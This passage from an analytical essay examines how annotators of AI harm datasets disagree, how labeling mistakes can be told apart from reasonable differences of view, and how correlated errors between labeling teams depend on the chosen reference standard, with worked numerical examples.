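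Suppose the model predicts that 80% of believers and 30% of other people would call the joke harmful. On average, 55% of a jury with six of each would vote "harmful", compared with 38% of a jury with two believers and ten others. The same predictions produce opposite majority verdicts, and the owner has to choose between them openly. When Gordon and colleagues had practitioners put together their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed.

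### How well the models predict people

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions for models of this kind. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, to which 15 teams submitted predictions. The models predicted the distribution of labels on each item in one task and each annotator's own label in the other. The 2023 competition used datasets on misogyny, hate speech and offensive language. The 2025 competition covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another, so it tests the methods but bears only indirectly on harm.

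The organizers stopped scoring with cross-entropy because earlier research had found that it can behave counterintuitively. For example, a model that predicts the joke's split perfectly, at 0.6, has a loss of 0.673. A model that predicts 0.9 for an item that everyone labels harmful has a loss of only 0.105, although its prediction is less accurate. For the irony data, the organizers instead used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. It is 0 for any perfect prediction, and for a prediction of 0.9 on the joke it is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

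On irony, the best system had an average distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that gives every item the same common distribution. With two labels, the distance is twice the gap in shares, so the best system was off by about 21 percentage points on average and the baseline by about 26. When predicting individual labels, the best system was wrong 29% of the time and the baseline 32%, and no other team did significantly better than the baseline.

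That is a small improvement for such complex methods. Results were much better on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the best system's error was 12% against a baseline of 35%. But that dataset had only four annotators, who had written explanations of their labels, and the leading systems used those explanations. Few harm datasets are likely to include such explanations.

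The three systems that best predicted label distributions first predicted each annotator's labels and then combined the results. The winning team found that examples of a person's past labels helped a lot and that demographic information made almost no difference, much as in PluriHarms. Another team, which used a smaller model, got some help from nationality and ethnicity. Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show how well the systems predict new annotators' labels.

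In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) looked at whose labels such models get wrong. They ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets, several of them about hate speech or abuse. For each annotator, they compared how often other people labeled the same texts differently with the models' error in predicting that annotator's labels.

The models did worse on people who disagreed more with others. For an annotator whose disagreement was one standard deviation above average, the models' mean squared error was higher by 0.025 of the squared rating range, or 250 on a scale from 0 to 100. The pattern held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms. They were surprised that the number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference.

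These models are worst at predicting people with unusual views, which is awkward for perspectivism because those are the people a majority vote ignores. When a model's prediction for someone is uncertain, it leans toward the majority answer, which is a bad guess for a dissenter. A less troubling explanation is that some of these annotators may be clicking at random, which would also make them disagree with everyone and be hard to predict. The study can't separate these explanations.

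Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset makers who want better predictions could write guidelines that increase agreement among annotators. That would probably raise the scores, but a strong perspectivist should be reluctant to do it, because it works by removing some of the variation she wants the model to learn.

### Does perspectivism validate prejudice?

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. These annotators have a perspective, and their labels vary systematically. If that is enough to make a label valid, a dataset should treat their labels as correct.

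Perspectivists can reply that keeping a label in the data isn't the same as endorsing it. A majority vote also doesn't protect against prejudice. If six of ten annotators share a prejudice, the vote makes their label the reference label and deletes the evidence that the other four objected. Someone with all the labels and some information about the annotators can at least discover the pattern, as Sap and colleagues did. Relativism doesn't oblige anyone to defer to a racist standpoint, because Ann can judge the label wrong from her own standpoint and refuse to act on it.

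The reply is a good argument for keeping the labels but a poor one for training on them as they are, because a soft label gives every annotator the same weight, including those whose judgments we have reason to distrust. A jury can give those annotators less weight, but choosing who belongs on it requires a moral judgment that can't be derived from the labels.

### Whose perspectives are in the data?

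Even a well-run annotator pool may not represent the public that a system affects. All PluriHarms raters lived in the United States and worked in English. People who sign up to label text online may also differ from the rest of the public in ways that a survey of age and ethnicity would miss.

Small samples make this worse. If a pool is evenly divided about the joke, ten annotators drawn from it will split five to five only 25% of the time and six to four, in one direction or the other, 41% of the time. So the joke's soft label of 0.6 is weak evidence about the pool and even weaker evidence about the public. With the 104 raters who remained in DICES, the margin of error on a 60% share is about nine percentage points.

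NLPerspectives (2025), the workshop that hosted the latest competition, lists including more voices in datasets as one of the main motives for perspectivism. Researchers can recruit annotators more widely or give more weight to groups that are scarce in the pool. But weighting can't help with groups that are missing altogether, and it assumes that the few annotators from a scarce group are typical of that group.

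A representative sample might not be what we want either. If a joke mocks Sikhs, who are a small minority in most countries, a sample that mirrors the population will consist almost entirely of people the joke doesn't target. Deciding whose labels should count requires a view about who has standing to complain, just as choosing a single correct label does.

### Is there anything left to call an error?

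Perspectivist researchers still remove bad work, although treating every label as a valid perspective seems to leave no way to tell a misclick from a sincere judgment. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who had spent suspiciously little time on the task or had given every conversation the same label. Both are signs that a rater wasn't reading, and researchers can detect them without a reference label.

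*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, attributes some disagreements among its annotators to error and others to differences in perspective. In some cases the differing answers were all correct, and some disagreements couldn't be classified. All three accounts of what makes a label correct allow for annotator error, since an annotator can misread a joke whether its harmfulness is a hidden fact, a matter of standpoint or indeterminate. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from noise.

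The objection applies more strongly to how researchers grade perspectivist models. Leonardelli and colleagues define the error rate as the share of cases in which the model failed to predict the label an annotator recorded. This score treats every recorded label as correct, so the labels serve in place of the gold program. If Ann meant to choose "harmful" but clicked the wrong button, the score penalizes a model that predicts her real opinion and rewards one that predicts the slip.

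## How can a labeling mistake be told apart from a reasonable difference?

Ann's misclick is a mistake whether or not the joke is harmful. She meant to choose "harmful", so "not harmful" was the wrong label for her to record, even if Ben would have chosen it.

Other mistakes are also separate from the dispute about harm. An annotator can misread an item. Suppose a chatbot quotes a user's request for an insult about Sikhs while refusing it. If Ann takes the quotation for the chatbot's own words, she is labeling a reply it never gave. An annotator can also have the facts wrong. Ben may think that adults should be free to take risks with drugs but should not be misled about those risks. If he believes that twice the recommended maximum dose is safe, he will pass a reply recommending it that he should reject by his own standard. An annotator may also reread a joke a month later and find that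 she can no longer defend her label. That case is less clear, because she may have changed her mind without having been wrong the first time.

Each of these comparisons checks the label against something the annotator already accepts or would accept: what she meant to click, what the item says, what the dose does, or what she thinks on reflection. A perspectivist can therefore count a mismatch as a mistake. These mistakes are hard to find because a dataset records only that Ann chose "not harmful", which looks the same whether it was a slip or a considered judgment.

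### Why annotators disagree about safety

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace disagreements about safety labels to three sources, which call for different remedies:

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operational failure: an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly | Labeling the user's prompt when the task is to label the reply | Better training and quality control |
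| Policy ambiguity: the wording leaves room for interpretation | A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quoting it to teach | A clearer policy |
| Value pluralism: annotators have different views of what is harmful | Believers and comedians judging a joke about a religion | Deliberation about how to accommodate both views |

A majority vote, the usual way to resolve disagreements, treats all three alike.

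The boundaries are not sharp. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that clearing up an ambiguity often requires a moral choice. If an annotator asks whether the ban covers slurs in a history lesson, any answer will favor some people's idea of offense over others'.

Ben's mistake about the dose doesn't fit any of the three sources, because he understands the task, the policy may be clear, and he may share everyone else's values. *Who and What?* (2026) describes other taxonomies, which also trace variation to the items themselves, for example to missing context, uncommon words or a mixture of languages. These causes are closer to Ben's case. An annotator who doesn't know a new slang word for a drug may pass a reply she would object to if she understood it.

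To find out which source is responsible, Oesterling and colleagues built an Annotator Policy Model for each annotator, a simple model of that person's labeling habits. They had GPT-4o list the safety-relevant words and phrases in a dataset of prompts and replies, then merged similar ones into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marked which concepts were present in each text, about ten on average. The concepts record what a text mentions, not whether the mention is harmful. From one annotator's labels, the model learns either how heavily each concept counts toward "unsafe" or a set of rules, such as "unsafe if the text mentions both of these concepts". It predicts "safe" unless the concepts indicate otherwise.

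These models predicted more than 80% of the labels that language models gave, and correctly predicted how the labels would change when the researchers edited the texts. They also recovered policy differences that the researchers had planted. In the DICES conversations, where over a hundred people rated the same chatbot replies, Oesterling and colleagues report that annotators sometimes misinterpreted the instructions and that demographic groups differed systematically in what they treated as unsafe.

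The method is better suited to finding habits than single mistakes. If someone keeps labeling the prompt instead of the reply, her model can reveal it. A misclick follows no rule, so it is among the labels the model fails to predict, along with any sincere judgments that the 483 concepts can't express. Other sincere judgments are awkward to express because a concept can only make a text less safe. A "history lesson" concept can't offset a slur, for example, so the model would need a separate concept for slurs used as insults.

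Even a perfect model of an annotator's habits wouldn't explain why she has them. Someone who never objects to replies about a certain drug may think adults should be free to take it, or may wrongly believe it is harmless. Her labels would be the same in both cases, and so would the rule a model learns from them. Asking her is the obvious way to find out, but Oesterling and colleagues avoid this because explanations are expensive to collect and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

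### Asking annotators to review their own labels

*VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines an annotation error as a label that someone gave for an invalid reason, and legitimate variation as different labels that people gave for valid reasons. The annotator who gave a reason decides whether it is valid.

The VariErr dataset is about language inference rather than harm. An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Four annotators, the paper's first author and three master's students in computational linguistics, labeled 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and explained each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

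At least a month later, each of the four annotators saw all the label-explanation pairs for each item, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They made 7,732 judgments on 1,933 pairs. A label on an item counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it endorsed their own explanation for it.

In one item, the premise is that a newspaper preprint can cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the premise mentions cents and not $5. On review she rejected this reasoning, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of her three colleagues accepted it. The label is therefore an error by her own standard but not by that of most of her colleagues. All four accepted the neutral label, which two annotators had explained by pointing out that the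 premise doesn't state a maximum.

The table compares what remained after the annotators reviewed their own explanations with what would have remained if each explanation had needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators. The agreement score, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| | Explanations | Distinct item labels | Labels per item | Agreement |
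|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 1,933 | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-review | 1,712 | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer review | 1,601 | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Self-review removed 129 of the 878 labels, or 15%. That is a lot of mistakes for trained annotators, but ordinary data may contain fewer, because these items came from a collection that people had already disagreed about. A lot of disagreement also remained after the annotators withdrew every label they no longer believed in. Agreement was only 0.50, and the average item still had 1.5 labels.

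Unpopular labels were often legitimate. A hundred crowd workers had labeled the same items for an earlier project, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues could rank the 878 labels by how few of those workers had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular labels, 35 were errors, compared with about 15 in a random hundred. Most of the other 65 were valid labels on items with more than one valid label, so deleting the 100 least popular would have removed more legitimate judgments than mistakes. GPT-4 was the best automatic method they tried. When it could read the explanations, 46 of the 100 labels it ranked as most likely to be wrong were errors, compared with 47 when labels were ranked using the other annotators' judgments.

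Withdrawing a label doesn't prove that it was a mistake. The annotators read everyone else's explanations before reviewing their own. They didn't know who had written each one, but they could see how many explanations supported each label. An annotator who sees that the other three chose neutral may notice a real flaw in her reasoning or may just lose confidence. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a failure to endorse, and annotators can slip in the second round too. If they had pressed the wrong button on 2% of the judgments about their own explanations, that alone would account for nearly 40 of the 221 withdrawn explanations.

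I would expect conformity to be a bigger problem for harm labels.

A labeler who misjudged a price can check the sentence again, but has nothing comparable to check after learning that three colleagues found a joke offensive.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues expected their procedure to work for other tasks but had not tried it on any. Later studies did similar work but did not repeat the procedure on harm labels. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a manual estimate of how much of the variation came from error when annotators judged how pieces of text are connected. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. Annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements to pure error.

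The study closest to harm labeling is *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), in which three of its authors relabeled social media posts, including hate speech, after reading other posts by the same user. The extra context can expose a misreading. But their agreement on hate speech was only 0.52, compared with 0.68 and 0.71 on the other two tasks, so some of their corrections may be differences of opinion. They were also correcting other people's labels. No published study seems to have asked annotators to review their own harm labels, as the VariErr annotators reviewed theirs.

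### Separating opinions, errors and forced choices

VariErr's annotators could give an item two labels. Most harm annotators have to pick one, even if they think either would be reasonable, so a label that looks like a firm opinion may be a nearly arbitrary choice.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models the choice of a single label separately from error. An annotator's stable response set contains the labels she would consistently endorse as reasonable for an item when working carefully. For a yes/no question about harm, the set can be "harmful" alone, "not harmful" alone, or both. If someone asked her for all the reasonable labels, an oversight might lead her to report a different set. When she has to choose one label, she picks it from the set she would have reported.

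For a single item, the model is

O = F(Eθ\*)

Here θ\* lists the shares of annotators with each stable response set. The matrix E gives the probability of reporting each set, given the stable one, and the matrix F gives the probability of choosing each label, given the reported set. The result, O, lists the shares of annotators who choose each label. (This θ\* is not the difficulty function θ(x), and this E is not the average over items.)

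Suppose that 30% of annotators would stably call the joke harmful, 20% would call it not harmful, and 50% think that either label is reasonable. So θ\* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.5). Let E be

| | Stable set: harmful | Stable set: not harmful | Stable set: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports harmful | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reports not harmful | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reports either | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each row by θ\* gives the reported sets:

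- harmful: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.34
- not harmful: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.26
- either: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Now let F be

| | Reports harmful | Reports not harmful | Reports either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses harmful | 1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Chooses not harmful | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

The share who choose "harmful" is 0.34 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.60, and the share who choose "not harmful" is 0.26 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.40. This is the same six-to-four split as in the earlier joke example, but very little of it comes from mistakes. An annotator's label is a mistake only if it lies outside her stable response set. Half of the annotators have a firm opinion, and 10% of them give a mistaken label, so 5% of all labels are mistakes. Annotators who find both labels reasonable can't give a mistaken one, even if they overlook one of the options.

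The same split could contain twice as many mistakes. If nobody found both labels reasonable, and 62.5% had the stable opinion "harmful" and 37.5% "not harmful", the same two matrices would still produce 60% and 40%, but 10% of the labels would be mistakes. Guerdan and colleagues point out that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced choices.

They recommend asking annotators for every label they consider reasonable, at least on a small sample of items that also have forced choices. In the example, this would show that 35% of the people who chose "not harmful" also accept "harmful". Adding them to the 60% who chose "harmful" brings the share who accept that label to 74%. A company that removes replies when at least 70% of people accept "harmful" would remove the joke based on these answers, but would keep it based on forced choices alone.

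In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters when a language model, called a judge, replaces human annotators. They used 11 rating tasks for properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency, and asked commercial language models for both forced choices and response sets, ten times per item. They then compared the judge that best matched people's forced choices to the judge that worked best for filtering content or estimating how common a property was.

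The models differed widely in how they chose when both labels seemed reasonable, so a judge could match people's forced choices well and still do badly at filtering. Comparing response sets picked better judges, and 100 items with both kinds of rating gave results almost as good as complete information. The human datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They repeated the analysis for a range of values. The experiments show that forced choices can mislead, but not how often this happens with toxicity in practice.

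### What if some annotators are more careless than others?

Paired ratings help estimate F, but they don't reveal E, because an annotator who misreads a reply will probably answer both questions wrongly. To keep the model simple, Guerdan and colleagues assume that the chance of an error on an item depends on an annotator's stable response set and not on who she is.

Correcting labels for the average error rate can make an estimate of opinion less accurate if carelessness and opinion are related. Suppose half of the annotators consider a reply harmful and never make a labeling mistake. The other half consider it harmless, but they hurry and choose the wrong label 20% of the time. The labels will then be 60% "harmful", although opinion is evenly divided. An analyst who knows that the average error rate is 10% and applies it to everyone will infer that 62.5% of annotators consider the reply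 harmful, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure.

The matrix E can hold a different error rate for each opinion, and the formula gives the right answer if those rates are correct. But the analyst would have to know how careless the people with each opinion are, which she can't learn from an average. The model makes a similar assumption about F, treating everyone who finds both labels reasonable as equally likely to choose "harmful", although a worried parent and a comedian may choose differently.

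### Mistakes that the annotator still believes

Annotators can't find a mistake by reviewing their own labels if they would make the same mistake again. When Ben rereads the reply about the dose, he still thinks the dose is safe, so he endorses his label. The definition of a stable response set doesn't settle his case either, because the answer depends on whether working carefully includes looking up the dose.

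VariErr contains labels that may be mistakes of this kind. Annotators rejected 153 explanations for the neutral label. The annotators who wrote them rejected 61, and only their peers rejected the other 92. Some of the 92 may contain errors that their writers missed, while others may be reasonable readings that the peers didn't appreciate. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose self-review as their strict test of error, which keeps a dissenter from being outvoted but also protects an annotator who is confidently wrong.

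Researchers could better distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences by reviewing labels in stages. An annotator would first reread the item alone, then see checked facts such as the recommended maximum dose, and only then read other people's arguments. A label she withdraws on rereading probably came from a slip or a misreading, and one she withdraws after learning the dose probably came from a false belief. A change after reading the arguments is harder to interpret, because she may have discovered a mistake or adopted someone else's standard.

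The facts must be ones the annotator considers relevant. Ben cares about misleading people, so learning the correct dose gives him a reason to change his label. If a supervisor tells him that any mention of recreational drugs is dangerous, she is asking him to accept a different view of harm, and his giving in doesn't show that his original label was a mistake.

### How two teams can share these mistakes

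Two labeling teams can both mislabel the same item even if they have different standards of harm. Suppose one team calls a reply harmful if it contains dangerous advice, and the other only if the user also seems likely to follow that advice. A user writes that he is about to take a drug, and the chatbot recommends twice the maximum dose. Both teams rely on the same outdated fact sheet and label the reply "not harmful". If they knew the correct maximum dose, both would call the reply harmful by their own standards, so their shared mistake is a coincident failure.

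Teams can also misread the same items. Suppose 10% of the items are refusals that quote an insult from the user's prompt. Each team misreads 30% of these refusals and labels them harmful, although it would consider them harmless if it read them properly. Each team mislabels 1% of the other items.

Let m(x) be the probability that a randomly drawn team gives item x a label outside the team's own stable response set. If the teams work separately, Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies with m(x) in place of θ(x), even if the teams disagree about which jokes are harmful. Suppose m(x) is 0.3 for 10% of items and 0.01 for the rest. The average mistake rate is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.039. If the two teams' mistakes were independent across items, both teams would be mistaken on about 0.15% of items. The actual rate is 0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0091, or 0.91%, which is about six times as high.

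Comparing the teams' labels, however, becomes less informative. With two labels and one oracle, two teams that are both wrong always give the same label. When each team has its own standard, they may not. Suppose Ann's team considers the joke harmful and Ben's team considers it harmless:

| Who slips | Ann's team records | Ben's team records | Labels agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Harmful | Not harmful | No |
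| Ann's team | Not harmful | Not harmful | Yes |
| Ben's team | Harmful | Harmful | Yes |
| Both teams | Not harmful | Harmful | No |

The two teams disagree when neither has made a mistake or when both have, and they agree only when exactly one has.

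## Is correlated labeling error well defined when several answers are reasonable?

Ann's team and Ben's team each had its own standard. The models of coincident failure apply a single standard to both teams, as does anyone measuring how often a dataset's labels are wrong under the rule they intend to apply. When several rules are reasonable, we can still use the models if we state the rule each time we count a failure.

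We call this rule an oracle, o, and the reference label it gives item x is o(x). A team fails on x under o if it gives any other label. The score v(x) and difficulty θ(x) become vₒ(x) and θₒ(x), and the rest of the model is unchanged. An oracle is admissible if a reasonable person could defend it. All admissible oracles label instructions for poisoning a child "harmful", but they differ on the joke about a religion, which makes the joke a contested item.

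For any one oracle, every quantity in the models is as well defined as before. But users of a dataset may have different oracles, so it matters which quantities depend on the oracle.

### What the disagreements between two teams fix

Suppose there are two teams, two labels and one oracle for both teams. On any item, either both teams are right, exactly one is wrong, or both are wrong. With only two labels, the teams disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. Adding their failure rates, pA and pB, therefore counts every disagreement once and every joint failure twice. If d is the disagreement rate, the share of items to which the teams give different labels, then

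pA + pB = d + 2 × P(both wrong)

and so

P(both wrong) = (pA + pB − d) / 2

This follows from the definitions, whatever the relationship between the teams. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) published an equivalent equation in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* for programs that sort noun phrases into categories such as rivers and vegetables. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023) argues in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* that their solution for programs with independent errors is wrong, but he accepts this equation as pure algebra.

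We can calculate d from the labels alone, so it is the same under every oracle, but the failure rates depend on the oracle. If changing the oracle raises the two failure rates by a total of ten percentage points, the joint failure rate rises by five points.

Platanios and colleagues noticed that reversing the correct answer to every question turns each error rate e into 1 − e but leaves the programs agreeing exactly as often as before. They rule this out by assuming that every program does better than chance, which is reasonable for questions about rivers. The assumption is much less useful for harm labels, because a dispute about harm reverses only some of the reference labels, and the teams may do better than chance both before and after the reversal.

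### One set of labels under two oracles

In an example set of 100 items, 80 are clear and 20 are contested. Two teams label every item separately, so on any given item neither label affects the other. Each team errs on a clear item with probability 0.05 and labels a contested item "harmful" with probability 0.2.

If the contested items are harmless, each team's failure rate is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, and both teams fail on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01 of the items. If the contested items are harmful, a team fails on them with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, and the results are very different:

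| | Contested items are harmless | Contested items are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of each team | 8% | 20% |
| Joint failure | 1% | 13% |
| Joint failure predicted by independence | 0.64% | 4% |
| Correlation between the teams' failures | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 14% |

The correlation is the covariance of the two failure scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both columns score the same labels, but against different oracles. Under the first oracle, the teams look almost independent, and a second opinion seems well worth getting. Under the second, most of one team's failures are shared by the other.

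We can't choose between the columns by assuming that teams do better than chance, because 8% and 20% are both well below one half. The columns also aren't the only possibilities. If half of the contested items are harmful and half are harmless, each team fails on 14% of the items and both fail on 7%. In this example, joint failure is always seven points below the failure rate because d is fixed at 14%.

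The choice of oracle also affects how much adding teams would help. If the contested items are harmless, a majority vote among three such teams is wrong on 2.7% of the items, much better than a single team's 8%. If they are harmful, the vote is wrong on 18.5%, hardly better than a single team's 20%.

Treating the reference labels as uncertain and averaging over the two oracles gives a definite failure rate without choosing between them, but on the contested items that rate gives no information about the teams. Suppose a coin toss settles the reference label of each contested item. Any label then has an even chance of being wrong, so a careful specialist and a person who guesses will both fail on about half of these items. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) makes the general point that when certainty in the reference answers is low, an expert may score no better than a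 random labeler.

A more cautious response is to report every value that the admissible oracles allow, which here would put joint failure between 1% and 13%. Economists and statisticians call a quantity partially identified when the data narrow it to a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) computes such ranges for the accuracy of medical tests under different assumptions about the accuracy of the reference test.

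In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) consider several language models that label texts as, say, toxic or not, with errors that may depend on each other in any way. Without outside information about the models' accuracy, any share of toxic texts from 0% to 100% fits the labels. This is still true if we assume that toxic texts get at least as many "toxic" labels on average as other texts, because the two averages could be equal.

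These studies assume that a patient either has the disease or doesn't, and that a text has a true label the analyst can't see. Better evidence could narrow their ranges to a single value. But if the joke has several defensible labels, the range for joint failure may remain even after everyone has seen all the evidence.

### Which kind of dependence survives a change of oracle?

Two teams' failures can be related in two ways. Something may connect the teams' labels on a particular item, such as a memo that both receive. Or the teams may work separately but find the same items hard. The covariance of their failures is the sum of the two:

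Cov(vA, vB) = E[Cov(vA, vB | x)] + Cov(θA, θB)

The first term on the right is the average covariance on a fixed item, and the second is the covariance of difficulty across items.

The first term is the same under every oracle. Let each team's label be 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "not harmful". A team's failure score equals its label if the item is harmless and 1 minus its label if the item is harmful. Changing the oracle's answer for an item therefore replaces both teams' scores with 1 minus their previous values, and the two sign changes cancel in the covariance.

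Suppose a supervisor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send two teams a memo about religious jokes. With the memo, each team independently calls a particular joke harmful with probability 0.4, and without it, neither team does. Each team therefore calls the joke harmful with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and both do with probability 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.08. If the joke is harmless, these are the error probabilities, and the covariance of the errors is 0.08 − 0.2² = 0.04. If the joke is harmful, each team errs with probability 0.8, and both err with probability 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 1 = 0.68. The covariance is again 0.68 − 0.8² = 0.04.

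So an investigator could detect the memo's influence without deciding whether the joke is harmful. But she would need many pairs of labels for the same joke, some from teams that got the memo and some from teams that didn't, because she can't detect a covariance on a single item from one label per team.

The second term does depend on the oracle. In the 100-item example the two teams share a difficulty function, so the term is just the variance of difficulty. It is 0.0036 if the contested items are harmless and 0.09 if they are harmful, 25 times as much. The reason is that difficulty on the contested items jumps from 0.2, not far from the 0.05 of the clear items, to 0.8. (Reversing the reference labels of all 100 items would leave the variance unchanged, since every θ would turn into 1 − θ.)

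In Eckhardt and Lee's model and in Littlewood and Miller's, the first term is zero, so all the dependence comes from the second. Their explanation of why separate teams fail together therefore relies entirely on the part of the covariance that requires an oracle.

### Teams with opposed views

Now suppose the second team instead says "harmful" with probability 0.8 on the contested items, with nothing changed on the clear items. If the contested items are harmless, the first team fails on 8% of all items and the second on 20%. If they are harmful, these rates swap, so the sum is 28% either way. The teams disagree on 21.2% of the items, so both fail on (28 − 21.2) / 2 = 3.4%, whichever oracle is right.

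If two teams call an item harmful with probabilities a and b, both are wrong with probability ab when the item is harmless and (1 − a)(1 − b) when it is harmful. The second probability minus the first is 1 − a − b, so the two are equal when a and b add up to 1, as 0.2 and 0.8 do. This holds for each item separately, so joint failure also stays at 3.4% if some contested items are harmful and others are harmless.

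The opposition doesn't have to be exact to be useful. If the second team said "harmful" with probability 0.9, the joint failure rate would be 3.8% under one oracle and 1.8% under the other, still a much narrower range than the 1% to 13% for two like-minded teams.

Hiring a team with opposed views cuts joint failure from 13% to 3.4% if the contested items are harmful, but raises it from 1% to 3.4% if they are harmless. The failures are still correlated, since if they were independent, both teams would fail together on 1.6% of the items under either of the two oracles. Both teams still find the contested items harder than the clear ones, though not to the same degree.

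The second team should also be as accurate as the first on the clear items. A team that contradicted the first one everywhere would rarely be wrong on the same items, but only because it would mislabel clear items such as poisoning.

An adjudicator still has to settle the disagreements, and opposed teams produce more of them. On average, about 14 of the 20 contested items reach her, compared with about 6 when the teams are like-minded. Like-minded teams agree on the other 14, usually on "not harmful", and nobody looks at those again.

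Suppose she settles the clear items correctly and rules "harmful" on every contested item that reaches her. With opposed teams, the final labels are wrong on 3.4% of the items if the contested ones are harmful, but on 17% if they are harmless. She now has to choose between the oracles, and the teams' labels don't help her choose. The advantage of opposed teams is that she knows there is a choice. Two like-minded teams would have agreed on most of the contested items, so those items would not have reached her.

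### Errors under every admissible oracle

Some labels, such as "not harmful" for the poisoning instructions, fail under every admissible oracle. In the 100-item example, the admissible oracles agree on the 80 clear items and differ on the 20 contested ones. For any label on a contested item, some admissible oracle gives the same label, so only labels on clear items can fail under every oracle. Each team has such failures on 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% of the items, and both teams fail together on 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.2%.

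This applies Kit Fine's treatment of vague words, which philosophers call supervaluationism, to labels. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) study it as one of several ways to combine the verdicts of different perspectives.

Under this method, "The king is bald or the king is not bald" is true overall because it is true from every perspective, even if the king is a borderline case and neither half is true overall. Similarly, if two teams disagree about a contested joke, "At least one of the teams failed" is true under every oracle, although neither "Ann's team failed" nor "Ben's team failed" is. The disagreement rate therefore measures a kind of error that exists under every oracle, but on contested items we can't use it to determine which team failed.

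Not everyone accepts that inference. List and colleagues explain that some logicians think "A or B" can be neither true nor false when A and B are each neither true nor false. On this view, two teams can disagree about the joke without its being true that one of them failed. Anyone who thinks disagreement about the joke is faultless should prefer this logic and count only disagreements on clear items as evidence of error.

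A company that wants a verdict on every item might take a majority vote among the admissible oracles. Suppose there are three oracles and two jokes. The first oracle labels both jokes harmful, the second labels only joke 1 harmful, and the third labels only joke 2 harmful. A majority vote then labels each joke harmful but rejects the claim that both are harmful, because only the first oracle labels both that way.

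List and colleagues show that this problem is hard to avoid. They consider sets of sentences that include all such combinations, and rules whose verdict on each sentence depends only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence. Any such rule that respects unanimity and always gives consistent, true-or-false verdicts must match the same single perspective in every case.

The result doesn't apply to a plain list of labels for unrelated items. One of the workarounds they describe is for the company to vote on each joke separately and derive the combined statements from those votes. But the vote only produces another oracle, whose set of labels may differ from that of every original oracle, and people who rejected the others may reject this one too.

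*The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023) applies a similar test to trained models, checking which predictions would stay the same if the training data had been labeled differently within some limit. It reports that some predictions from linear models pass, while others flip when only a few labels change.

Failure under every admissible oracle is a strict standard that few people could object to, but it depends on which oracles we admit. If we reclassify 10 of the 80 clear items as contested, each team's rate of such failures falls from 4% to 3.5%, even though its labels haven't improved. A developer who wants a low rate therefore has a reason to count more views as reasonable.

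### Where the identity stops working

With three or more labels, two teams can both be wrong and still disagree. If the right label is "borderline", for example, one team may say "harmful" and the other "harmless". Let w be the share of items on which both teams are wrong in different ways. The disagreement rate now includes those items, so the identity becomes

P(both wrong) = (pA + pB − d + w) / 2

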